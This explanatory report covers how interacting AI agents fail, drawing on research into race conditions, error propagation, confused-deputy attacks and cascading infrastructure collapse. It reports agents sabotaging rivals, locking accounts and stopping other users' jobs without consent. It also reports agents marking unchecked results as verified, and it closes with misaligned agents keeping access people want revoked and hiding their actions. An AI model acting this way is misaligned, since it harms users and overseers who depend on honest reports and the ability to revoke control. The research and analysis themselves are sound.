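No AI agent took part in the AWS outage or the Virginia events, but AI agents that share a system can still act on outdated information, trigger one another's responses, and all resume work at the same moment after an outage. Agents that use language models may act on outdated information more often, because they can spend minutes reasoning between reading a value and acting on it.

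However, fixed rules are easier to analyse than a language-model agent's behaviour. Engineers could reconstruct the AWS race condition step by step, and a grid planner can ask each data centre how many voltage dips make it switch to backup power. A language-model agent has no such threshold, and it may respond differently to the same conditions next time. That variation could sometimes help, since the data centres would have disturbed the grid less if they had switched at different moments. But agents built on similar models may not vary much.

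*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a race between two language-model agents on a live cluster of servers. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of its software, while the other had to create a trial copy of one of those services. The repair agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the other agent read the faulty version before it was repaired. Both reported success, but the new copy ran the faulty software and would have received customer traffic at the next release.

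The researchers argue that a stronger model would not have acted differently, because every step was correct when the agent took it. This is not entirely convincing, because the repair agent's final check did list the new copy, but the agent decided that it was outside the task. A more careful agent might have looked into it.

Agents without coordination reached a correct final state in 13% of trials on ten pairs of tasks that the researchers designed to conflict. Ordinary work would go wrong much less often, because *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (2026) points out that most changes to a cloud do not conflict. When changes do conflict, an agent often finds out only when the cloud provider returns an error, but the trial copy produced no error.

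### One agent for each user, or one for everyone

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes miscoordination from conflict. In miscoordination, agents share a clear objective but cannot align their behaviour to achieve it. In conflict, agents have different goals and end up with a result that could have been better for some without being worse for anyone. The AWS Enactors had the same goal, so their race resembles miscoordination. The case of the cost and reliability agents is closer to conflict, because each pursues its own target even though they serve the same company.

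To illustrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, following the American convention, and another to pull over to the left, following an Indian one. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others. They do not expect conflict to decline in the same way, and more capable agents could make it worse.

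In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested agents whose users want different things from one shared resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared a single agent that served everyone with a team in which each user had their own agent. The agents in a team could message one another. The table shows results for two Claude models. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs. The other figures are percentages of the best possible result.

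| Shared resource | Opus 5, one for everyone | Opus 5, one per user | Sonnet 5, one for everyone | Sonnet 5, one per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. The single agent met a user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

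The teams failed in different ways. With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen agents. Agents on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, although the group usually scored higher when they did.

The group bookings failed partly because of a race condition. Another agent nearly always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had seen it before ordering only 47–67% of the time. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without the block. In the clinic, however, Opus 5 teams did better when they couldn't send messages, perhaps because they could still coordinate through shared patient notes.

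Teams given clear priorities often did at least as well as the single agent. Firmer booking instructions raised the clinic teams to 95% with Opus 5 and 92% with Sonnet 5, both above the single agent. On the computing budget, teams of four and eight also outperformed the single agent when a lead agent ranked jobs by value, but teams of sixteen did not.

These remedies may not be available when separate companies share infrastructure. A single agent would need access to every company's private information and systems, and its failure would affect all of them. A lead agent would need authority that the other companies accept. The scenarios were designed to make agents compete for scarce resources, so the results do not show how often agents interfere with one another in ordinary use.

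### Can agents settle conflicts themselves?

Unlike the cost agent, which follows a fixed rule, language-model agents can work out why another agent keeps undoing their changes. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, at first without knowing about one another. With every model tested, the agents began to sabotage each other's work, for example by stopping rival programs or locking accounts.

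Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, whereas 98% of the 120 runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Some agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a speed contest and the losers gave way. This settled the dispute, but some users did not get what they had asked for. Anthropic warns that greater capability does not reliably make agents more cooperative, since its strongest models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce.

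In their experiment on operations work, Lyu and colleagues added software that notified an agent whenever another agent changed something the first had read. The agent then judged whether the change mattered and corrected only the affected part of its work. With the trial copy, the agent replaced the faulty version within seconds. Across the ten pairs of tasks, agents misjudged a notification in only 5 of 100 trials. A small, inexpensive model was enough, which suggests that the main difficulty was learning about the conflict in time.

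Agents may also need a way to avoid all making the same choice. In another Anthropic experiment, agents that shared a limited job queue and could not communicate sent it 2.4 million requests in one run, of which it accepted 117. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested giving each agent a different number, in groups of nine agents with eight jobs to complete. With the model Sol, this raised the average from 6.0 completed jobs to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.1. Different numbers did not help with Haiku, which made the same choice every time.

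Whether agents can settle a conflict also depends on how much time they have. The runs with Anthropic's newer models mostly settled within two hours, but the website in the server example loses most of its capacity within one minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts an outage in which agents' repairs make the original fault worse before anyone calls a person. Engineers would have to understand both the fault and the agents' changes, possibly while the agents were still making more.

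## How does an error spread from one agent to the next?

An error spreads when one AI agent produces a wrong output and other agents use it as input and act on it. In the server example, by contrast, the cost and reliability agents worked from real readings, and their combined actions caused the trouble. Agents built on similar models can also make the same mistake independently, but then no message passes between them that anyone could check.

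Suppose an agent at a cloud provider investigates slow requests and wrongly concludes that a database is overloaded. It writes this in an incident record. A customer's agent reads the record and moves its traffic to a second, healthy database, and the extra traffic overloads it. A third agent sees this overload and takes it as confirmation of the original diagnosis.

### The channels between agents

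Errors spread most visibly through the messages in which one agent gives another a task or reports what it has found. The two agents can run on models from different makers, because both read ordinary language. A message can lose or distort information at the start of a job. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In about ten, the managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the agents that did the work never saw the original.

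Agents can also influence one another through shared files and memory, without exchanging messages. An entry in an incident record, a code repository or a memory store remains after its author has finished working. An agent that reads the entry weeks later may have no way to ask the author what it was based on.

An error can also spread through delegated permissions. In the prod-api example, a wrong diagnosis could lead one agent to give another write access for an unnecessary repair.

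Errors can also spread through tools, though this is less obvious. A tool's reply enters the same text the model takes its instructions from, so the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that a tool can send instructions back to the model. They add that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so a company that supplies one popular tool may influence agents from many makers.

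### How a guess becomes a fact

A false statement often looks more reliable after an agent has passed it on. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, explain that a handoff leaves out the agent's uncertainty. An agent may think that a database fault is 55% likely and a network fault 45% likely, but it has to choose one command. If it chooses to add database capacity, its command looks the same as one from an agent that is 99% sure of a database fault. The next agent receives a complete, correctly formatted command with no sign of the doubt. *LProp* (2026) describes the same problem and adds that later agents then miss chances to verify what they inherited.

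Uncertainty accumulates along a chain of agents, even when each agent treats the previous one's output as certain. Suppose three agents work in sequence, and each is right 80% of the time when its input is right. If one mistake is enough to spoil the result, the final conclusion is right only about 51% of the time (0.8³). A final agent that takes its input for granted would still report 80% confidence.

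Shi and colleagues found that giving the receiving agent a signal of uncertainty reduced its overconfidence with every model they tested. Their experiments were small. They mainly argue that agents should pass on part of the model's internal state, because a single number cannot convey why a decision is doubtful. Sharing internal state would be hard between agents from competing makers. A sentence listing what the first agent did not check would lose more information than the internal state, but any agent could read it.

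*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) notes that repeated exposure to unsupported claims can lead agents to adopt the same beliefs and become overconfident. If three records list the database as the cause of a failure and all three are based on one guess, they look like three separate findings unless each record includes its source.

### A reproduction number for errors

Epidemiologists describe how a disease spreads by its reproduction number, *R*, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. The same idea works for errors. Suppose each agent with an error passes it to three others, and each of them adopts it with probability 0.4. Then

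*R* = 3 × 0.4 = 1.2

Every error produces 1.2 new ones on average. The number of new adopters grows by a fifth at each step and, in a large enough network, can grow without limit. If checking halves the chance of adoption, *R* falls to 0.6. The error still reaches some agents, but the average outbreak, counting the first agent, is only

1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 agents

A check that misses many errors can therefore still prevent large outbreaks, as long as it brings *R* below 1. If *R* is above 1, a large outbreak is possible but not certain. With an *R* of 1.2 in this example, 22% of errors never reach a second agent, and about 56% in total eventually die out by chance.

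Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, derive a more detailed version. For a network of similar agents with *k* links each, it comes to

*R* = *s* × σ/(σ + ν) × *kT*/γ

Here *s* is the share of agents that do not already know the claim is false. Exposed agents adopt the claim at rate σ and reject it at rate ν, so the chance of adoption is σ/(σ + ν). An agent with the error sends it down each link at rate *T* and corrects itself at rate γ. In the example, *s* is 1, the chance of adoption is 0.4, *k* is 3 and *T*/γ is 1. A company can therefore lower *R* by warning agents in advance, by having them check claims before adopting them, or by correcting errors sooner.

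Extra links between agents are dangerous when they increase the number of messages sent. If every link carries its own messages, doubling the links doubles *R*. But if each agent can send only a fixed number of messages, extra links divide them among more recipients, and *R* stays the same. A shared incident record has no such limit, because a single entry reaches every agent that reads it.

More links also let each agent compare more answers. Niu and colleagues consider 32 agents, each with a 65% chance of being right. To reach 90% accuracy by majority vote, every agent has to hear from at least 16 others. At the exposure rate they assume, if an agent has a one-third chance of adopting a false claim, a network with 16 to 24 links per agent reaches that accuracy and keeps *R* below 1. If the chance is two-thirds, no network does both. The workable range is probably narrower for real agents,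 because the calculation assumes that their answers are independent.

### Testing the effect of more links

Niu and colleagues also ran an experiment with six copies of the model grok-4.3 and 36 invented questions. Each copy had a private source with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%. The researchers gave one copy a false answer, which its neighbours received with a stated reliability of 80%. The last column covers only the 12 questions on which they let the error run its full course.

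| Links per agent | Neighbours that adopted the error | Share of exposed neighbours | Share of the other five agents that ever adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% | 33% |

More links between agents led more of them to adopt the error only because more agents heard the claim. This result follows almost entirely from the set-up. The model always accepted the source with the higher stated reliability, so the two agents with sources below 80% adopted the error and the others never did. Niu and colleagues therefore call the experiment a test of instruction-following, which does not measure how readily errors spread on their own.

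The experiment does show a limit of the reproduction number. With four or five links, the first agent caused more than one adoption on average, but the error stopped spreading once there were no agents left that would adopt it.

### Where real networks differ from the model

The simple calculation unrealistically assumes both that every agent has the same number of links and that agents decide independently whether to adopt an error.

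Agents on the same model may all believe a claim or all reject it. An average adoption rate of 0.4 could then mean that every agent believes 40% of errors and no agent believes the rest. A check that halves the average to 0.2 would still leave a fifth of errors that every agent believes. Each of those has an *R* of 3, so the average of 2.5 agents per error no longer holds. Mixing models would help if the models believe different falsehoods.

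Some agents also have far more influence than others. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted an outdated notice about a data source's move in six popular multi-agent frameworks. In two of them, a central agent coordinates the rest. There, the error spread to 100% of the agents when it started at the central agent, but to only 10% and 16% when it started at an ordinary worker.

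When the researchers gave the notice to the first agent in each framework, it eventually reached every agent in five of the six, including some set-ups with reviewer agents. These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary mistakes, because the notice was part of the first agent's basic instructions, which a model has more reason to trust than a message from another agent.

Xie and colleagues then fitted a spreading model to the results. The chance that an error passed along one link in one round ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, depending on how the agents were connected. It was lowest in groups whose agents talked to one another directly, but the error still reached 98% of those agents because they were exposed to it repeatedly. An agent that receives the error from three others, each with a 0.37 chance of passing it on, adopts it with probability 1 − 0.63³, or 75%. The fitted chance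 that an agent later dropped the error was at most 2.5% per round.

Delay therefore makes correction harder. In another test, agents had already produced one round of work based on the error when the researchers intervened early, and almost four rounds when the researchers intervened late. These figures measure how much there was to undo, but not whether the correction succeeded.

Finally, *R* is a poor guide to the risk for one particular agent. If ten agents work in sequence and each adopts an error from the one before with probability 0.9, *R* is below 1. The error would die out in a long enough chain, but an error by the first agent still reaches the tenth 39% of the time. This matters if the tenth agent is the one that can delete data.

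### One shared fault against one local fault

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared giving a false statement to one agent with putting it in the input that all agents share. They used three Qwen models and six ways of connecting agents, such as a sequence, a debate and a mesh. The agents answered questions that require facts from several documents.

The shared fault lowered average accuracy by 16–27 percentage points, depending on the model, while the local fault lowered it by about 2–4. The largest model was the most accurate without faults, but it lost 21–33 points in every arrangement when the fault was shared. The size of the loss also depended on the arrangement. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in an arrangement with rounds of feedback.

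A local fault probably does less harm than a shared one because the other agents still have the correct information, but a local fault can become shared. The provider's wrong diagnosis is local while it exists only in one agent's working notes. Once the agent writes it in the incident record, every agent that relies on the record has the same false input and may have nothing to check it against.

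Yu and colleagues also tried to predict the behaviour of a group from tests of its members. For each agent, they measured how much an error in the input changed the output, then combined these responses along the links. If *W* is a table of the responses between connected agents and *L* is the number of links in the longest path, the combined effect is

*I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ

where *I* stands for the effect at the starting point and each further term for paths that are one link longer. If two agents in sequence each halve an error, a quarter of it remains. If it reaches the final agent by two such routes, the quarters add up to a half.

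The predicted and measured effects had an average rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the paths. The approach also helped locate a disabled agent, succeeding 77% of the time, compared with 43% for checking each agent's output against normal. Testing each agent and mapping the links can apparently reveal a good deal about how a group will fail. A single company could do both, but when the agents belong to separate companies, usually nobody has both the test results and the map.

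The researchers also used the method to choose one agent to receive relevant documents. This raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average and used 16% more text than giving the agents no documents. They tested this without planted faults, so the result shows that evidence helps in general, but not that documents would have undone the damage from a shared error.

### Do later agents correct earlier ones?

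Errors can shrink as agents pass them on. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own version. A score from 0 to 1 measured how much of an answer lacked factual support. It fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains and from 0.422 to 0.272 in the three-agent chains.

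The researchers also followed individual claims from one answer to the next. Later agents corrected 35.2% of them and weakened another 19.4%, but left 21.3% as unsupported as before and made 7.3% worse. They deleted 11.4% and made false corrections to 3.8%. The deletions and false corrections help explain why factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell from 0.789 to 0.769 even though unsupported claims became rarer.

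The chains mixed GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B, which seems to have reduced unsupported claims. The mixed chains had an unsupported-claim score of 0.272, compared with 0.371 when a single model revised its own answer. However, they were slightly less accurate than one agent that answered once, and also less accurate than an agent that looked up documents. A different model can remove doubtful statements, but it cannot supply facts that neither model knows.

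The order of the models also mattered. Across the six possible orders, the final score ranged from 0.263 with LLaMA last to 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. All six orders use the same three models, so diversity alone cannot explain the difference. A company would need to know which model revises best and put it last. In the main runs, each model's average score exactly matches the average for its position, so GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and LLaMA always third. Those runs therefore cannot separate the effect of adding a third agent from the effect of using LLaMA as that agent.

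These results look more encouraging than those of Xie and colleagues, but the agents had an easier task. A model can use its training to recognise a false claim about photosynthesis, but training data doesn't show whether a company has moved a data source or whether a particular database is overloaded tonight. Most operational errors are of this kind, so a second model can correct them only if it checks the system itself.

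Agents may not use evidence even when it is available. Wang and colleagues had Claude read the full logs of their 95 failed runs and trace each failure back to its source. Errors entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through a run in the larger of the two collections. They then passed through a median of five recorded steps before the failure became visible. Often, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and one of the two acted on it.

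In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

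An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan based on the same false belief, so the problem returned in another form. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the failures, but they did not rerun the tasks with such a reviewer.

The study covers only failures, so it cannot show how often agents catch errors in time. It also relies on one AI model, Claude, to read the logs, and no human checked the full set. In runs where people had already marked the decisive mistake, Claude placed the error's origin within one step of it 59% of the time. Most of the larger differences arose because Claude traced the error further back.

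### When checking is nobody's job

In some teams, agents see a problem and leave it to someone else. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of nine, all running the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides from patient records whom to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. In the basic team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another.

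With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, compared with 12–17 for the other models. A company therefore cannot predict how a model will behave in one team from its general ability or its behaviour in another team.

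Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why people are less likely to help when others are present. Coders in teams mostly kept to their own part of the program. They ran the whole program less often, so they noticed missed patients less often. When they did notice, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent.

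Across the five models, the single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases on average. This gap shrank to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, so these behaviours account for 84% of the gap. This is a statistical association, and it was weaker for the news recommender, where it held consistently with only one model.

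Keeping to an assigned task is usually desirable in an agent with operational authority. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested caused damage by doing more than their task required. But the sepsis teams show that keeping to the task can also cause problems, because each coder can stay within its limits while nobody checks the result.

The most reliable remedy was for the manager to name one coder as safety lead, responsible for the complete system and free to change any file, and to write a document with safety requirements for everyone. This brought the teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, but a gap of 8 points remained on the news recommender with Opus 4.6. Naming a lead without the document worked less consistently, and the document alone helped only modestly. The document apparently made the coders' choices more cautious, since they did not test the program more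 often.

Several plausible alternatives did not reliably work. Reviews by other agents were not enough, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only partly with two models. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety was not enough either.

All the teams used Claude models, and one manager could give the lead access to everything, but agents at separate companies have no shared manager. A lead is also a central agent like those in the experiments by Xie and colleagues, so its own errors could reach the whole team.

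### Planted instructions and the confused deputy

People can also plant false statements or instructions deliberately, and these spread through the same channels as honest mistakes. In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement example, an attacker who controls a minor tool uses the purchasing agent as a confused deputy. The finance system carries out the attacker's requests because the agent's credential is valid and does not show who the agent is acting for.

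The harm can then spread because other agents in the example already rely on the purchasing agent and have little reason to check a contract it has changed. The logs record every action under the purchasing agent's name, which makes the actions look legitimate. This delays discovery, because an investigator would first have to suspect an agent whose records all look normal.

In a simpler case from the guidance, nobody takes over any software. An employee without special rights asks an update agent to install a security patch and clear the firewall's logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it and it does not check whether this employee may give such an order. In another case, a customer-support agent keeps relying on permission checks from when it started, so an attacker who controls one of its components can reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Giving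 agents separate identities and isolating them from each other can limit this spread. All these cases are invented, so they illustrate how the problem works but are not evidence of how common it is.

Agents may adopt planted errors more often than the rates measured with accidental errors, because an attacker can choose what to plant and where. Fact-checking is also a weaker defence against planted errors. An agent can check a claim that a database is overloaded by looking at the database, but an instruction to pay an invoice is neither true nor false. The agent has to find out whether the sender is entitled to give it, and a message from another company's agent may not contain enough information to decide.

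## Could these failures add up to a catastrophe?

No known failure of an AI agent has come close to a catastrophe. The Kiro outage affected one Amazon service, and the deletion at PocketOS affected the customers of one small company. For a failure to be catastrophic, agents would have to control essential services, and those services would have to stay down for a long time.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) defines a scale of harm for its survey of 272 AI experts. An outcome is catastrophic on this scale if it causes, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a collapse of infrastructure that leaves several countries without power. A nationwide internet blackout is one level lower, at "severe".

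The scale does not include duration, which matters a great deal for infrastructure. If several countries lose power for an afternoon, most people are merely inconvenienced, but if the outage lasts a month, many could die for lack of clean water, heating or medicine.

The argument that agents could cause a disaster of this kind has four premises:

1. Agents gain authority over essential services, such as power, water, payments and hospitals.
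2. Their failures happen at the same time or spread from one sector to another.
3. The harm grows faster than people can repair the damage.
4. People can no longer run the services by hand in the meantime.

The argument depends on all four premises, so the outcome is less likely than any one of them. If each had a 30% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. But they are probably not independent, because staff get less practice once agents run a service, which slows recovery. If each later premise had a 60% chance once the earlier ones held, the total would be 0.3 × 0.6³, or about 6%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the links between the premises matter as much as the premises themselves.

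### Authority over essential services

Agents can already change live cloud systems, and many essential services rely on the same clouds. There is less evidence that agents directly control systems within those services. Thapa and colleagues, who reviewed 226 sources on AI in critical infrastructure, conclude that operators are adopting generative AI and agents faster than they are developing ways to make sure these are safe. Some employees use these tools without approval ("shadow AI"), for example to troubleshoot equipment.

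The main objection is that regulated sectors adopt new technology slowly. Thapa and colleagues themselves describe long procurement cycles, layers of approval and a risk-averse culture. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) also notes that human operators still run power grid control centres.

This is a good reason to doubt that agents will directly control many power grids within the next few years, but an AI system can also cause harm through its advice. In a scenario from Thapa and colleagues, a grid operator uses an AI assistant to sort incidents, and an attacker tampers with a document that the assistant consults. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, a rushed employee accepts it, and other tools then reuse the false information. The grid ends up in the same state as if the assistant had held operational authority itself.

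### When two networks depend on each other

Agents at different companies can fail together because they share suppliers and, to a considerable extent, make the same mistakes. Failures can also spread from one type of infrastructure to another. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) developed an influential mathematical model of this in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. Their example is a power network and the communications network that controls it, whose computers get their electricity from the power stations.

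The model pairs each station with one computer. Each station or computer also has random links to others in its own network, *k* on average. It works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster, the largest connected part of its network.

The cascade begins when a random share of the stations fails. The computers they power shut down, which cuts other computers off from the main cluster. Those computers fail too, and so do the stations they control. This isolates more stations, and the failures continue back and forth until the remaining stations and computers can support one another.

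Let *p* be the share of stations that survive the initial failure, and *P* the share still working at the end. For a single network that depends on nothing else,

*P* = *p*(1 − e⁻ᵏᴾ)

The bracket is the chance that at least one of a station's links leads to the main cluster. With two dependent networks, both the station and its computer need such a link, so the bracket appears twice:

*P* = *p*(1 − e⁻ᵏᴾ)²

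The square makes the collapse abrupt. When *P* is small, the bracket is roughly *kP*, so a single network can shrink to a small working core and remain stable as long as *pk* is greater than 1. With two networks, the right-hand side is roughly *pk*²*P*², which is less than *P* when *P* is small enough, so a small core keeps losing members until almost nothing is left.

For *k* = 4, the equations give these results:

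| Stations that fail at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

A single network of this kind collapses completely only when 75% of its stations fail at the start. In general, it collapses when the share of stations that survive the initial failure falls to 1/*k*. Two dependent networks collapse when that share falls to about 2.455/*k*, which here means that just under 39% of the stations have failed. At that point, the share of stations still working at the end of the cascade drops abruptly from 31% to practically zero.

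The collapse may also come with little warning. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010), a review by some of the same researchers, describes simulations close to the threshold in which the number of working stations barely changed for many rounds and then suddenly dropped to zero. An operator who watched only that number might think the worst was over.

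These results come from an idealised model in which links are random, networks are infinitely large, and nothing is repaired. Every station needs exactly one computer and fails immediately without it. In practice, engineers choose where to build connections, and many sites have batteries or generators.

The assumption of complete dependence matters most. In simulations that Havlin and colleagues report, the collapse was still abrupt when 80% of each network depended on the other, but gradual when 10% did. They also applied the model to a map of Italy, which had a national blackout in September 2003. In this simulation, the failure of one power station brought down more than half of the system. But they assumed that each computer drew its power from the nearest station, so the result illustrates how a cascade could work without establishing what happened in the actual blackout.

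The model contains no AI agents, but it suggests that they could make infrastructure more fragile by adding dependencies between networks. In the model's terms, a power station is independent if its staff can run it without outside communications. If only an agent in a distant data centre can run it, the station depends on the communications network. Handing control to such agents could therefore bring the system closer to an abrupt collapse, even if they never made a mistake.

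There is very little direct evidence of AI failures that spread between sectors. Thapa and colleagues reviewed 226 sources, only 23 of which deal with the spread of failures between systems. They call the evidence sparse but think the consequences could be serious. Large cascades are rare and hard to observe, so a lack of evidence does not mean that the risk is small, but without more evidence nobody has a sound basis for estimating it.

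### A scenario for the power grid

Darius and colleagues worked out in detail how interacting agents might cause a blackout. They imagine a future grid with agents at every level. Some manage the solar panels and batteries in homes, others pool and sell electricity from many homes, and others forecast demand or relieve overloaded power lines.

The trouble starts in the electricity market when an optimistic forecast leads some trading agents to buy, which raises the price. Trend-following agents then buy as well, and news of the increase attracts more buyers. Sellers' agents may also learn to match one another's price increases without any agreement between the companies.

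In the blackout scenario, the agents develop their own compressed signals to coordinate efficiently. Engineers cannot read these signals, so they have trouble telling normal messages from abnormal ones. A small fault, or an attacker who has learned the signals, then disrupts the coordination, and failures spread through the power and communications networks.

This scenario is hypothetical, although experiments support some parts of it. Darius and colleagues cite a system in which agents communicated up to 30–40% less while keeping a grid's voltage stable. This is evidence that agents can coordinate with less communication, but not that doing so leads to a blackout. The research on signals that agents invent themselves also mostly concerns agents that learned together by trial and error, whereas agents built on language models usually exchange ordinary text, which engineers can read.

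The argument that a market failure would spread to the physical grid is also weak. A price bubble costs customers money, but it does not overload a power line unless it also changes how much electricity the line carries. Even then, protective equipment can disconnect the line.

### Harm that outruns recovery

Simultaneous failures do disproportionate harm because repair crews are limited. Suppose the crews in a region can restore 50 sites a day. If 50 sites fail, the crews need one day, and the sites lose 25 days of service in total, or half a day each on average. If 5,000 sites fail, the crews need 100 days, and the sites lose 250,000 days of service. A hundred times as many failures therefore cause ten thousand times as much lost service. In general, if *n* sites fail and crews restore *c* a day, the total loss is

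*n*² / (2*c*)

Backup supplies also help much less in a large failure. A generator with three days of fuel easily covers the small outage, but in the large one, 4,850 of the 5,000 sites are still waiting when the fuel runs out.

Thapa and colleagues argue that AI could also leave people less time to respond. Failures in connected software can spread as fast as the automation runs, whereas those in physical systems may take hours. Before people can contain a failure, they have to notice it, confirm the alert, work out the cause and get approval to act. Thapa and colleagues find that many operators lack staff with the right expertise and have few plans for incidents that involve AI. This is a judgement from the literature, and the paper does not measure response times.

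The strongest reply is that a fast failure may not last long. Protective devices disconnect equipment before it is damaged, so most of it still works once the software problem is over. Hospitals have generators, and local crews can often restore their own area without waiting for the rest of the country. The AWS outage of October 2025 ended within a day, and the Virginia events did not cause a wider blackout.

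This reply is convincing for most software failures, but weaker if a bad command destroys equipment that takes months to replace, or if the failure also disables the tools crews need for repairs. Safeguards can also make a disturbance worse, as they did in Virginia. Thapa and colleagues warn that AI-based protection systems could similarly react to one another.

### Can people still run the service by hand?

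Engineers worried about the loss of manual skills long before there were AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operators rather than solve them. Companies often leave a person to watch the system and take over when it fails. That person needs the manual skill to stabilise the process and the knowledge to diagnose the fault.

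Both are hard to keep up without practice. In studies Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions. When inexperienced operators tried, the output swung back and forth around the target, much as the number of servers did in the example of the cost and reliability agents. Physical skills fade without use, so a skilled operator who only watches a screen for years may end up performing like a beginner.

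People also usually have to take over after something has already gone wrong, so they may need more skill than normal operation requires. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) points out that they need time to switch from monitoring to controlling and may not know what led to the problem. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to office work in which people supervise AI agents.

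Recent evidence about people who supervise agents mostly concerns their attention. Anthropic's experiment on approval fatigue, for example, measured vigilance over a single session, whereas manual skills fade over months or years. There is little evidence on how well engineers can repair a service after a long period of leaving repairs to an agent, partly because few agents have had that authority for long.

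For now, people can often step in, as engineers did during the AWS outage. Companies can preserve the skills this requires through regular drills, as long as they are willing to pay for practice that seems unnecessary while the agents work well.

Some services, however, never had a manual mode. No team could direct every request in a large cloud by hand. Engineers need to be able to restore these services with simpler automation, without the agents. An engineer who joined after the agents took over may never have done this.

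### A shared aim instead of a shared mistake

The argument so far concerns accidents, in which agents try to do their job and fail. Agents could also cause harm because they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals that conflict with those of the people who made or use them. If training gave a model such a goal, every copy could have it. Agents at hundreds of companies might then misuse their authority in similar ways, for example by keeping access that people want to revoke. They would not need to communicate, because copies of the same model may respond to the same situation in the same way.

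Misaligned agents could do more damage than agents that make mistakes. Accidental errors often counteract one another, and they usually stop once someone fixes the cause. Agents with a shared goal could wait for a good moment, target the most important systems and hide what they had done. Buldyrev and colleagues assumed that the first stations fail at random, but an agent that can choose which stations to shut down might cause a collapse with far fewer.

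Some protections against accidents would also stop working. Having a second agent approve each change does not help if both agents have the same goal. Physical limits still help, because a protective relay disconnects an overloaded line whatever caused the overload. But engineers would have to make the repairs without any copy of the model, which again requires people who know how.

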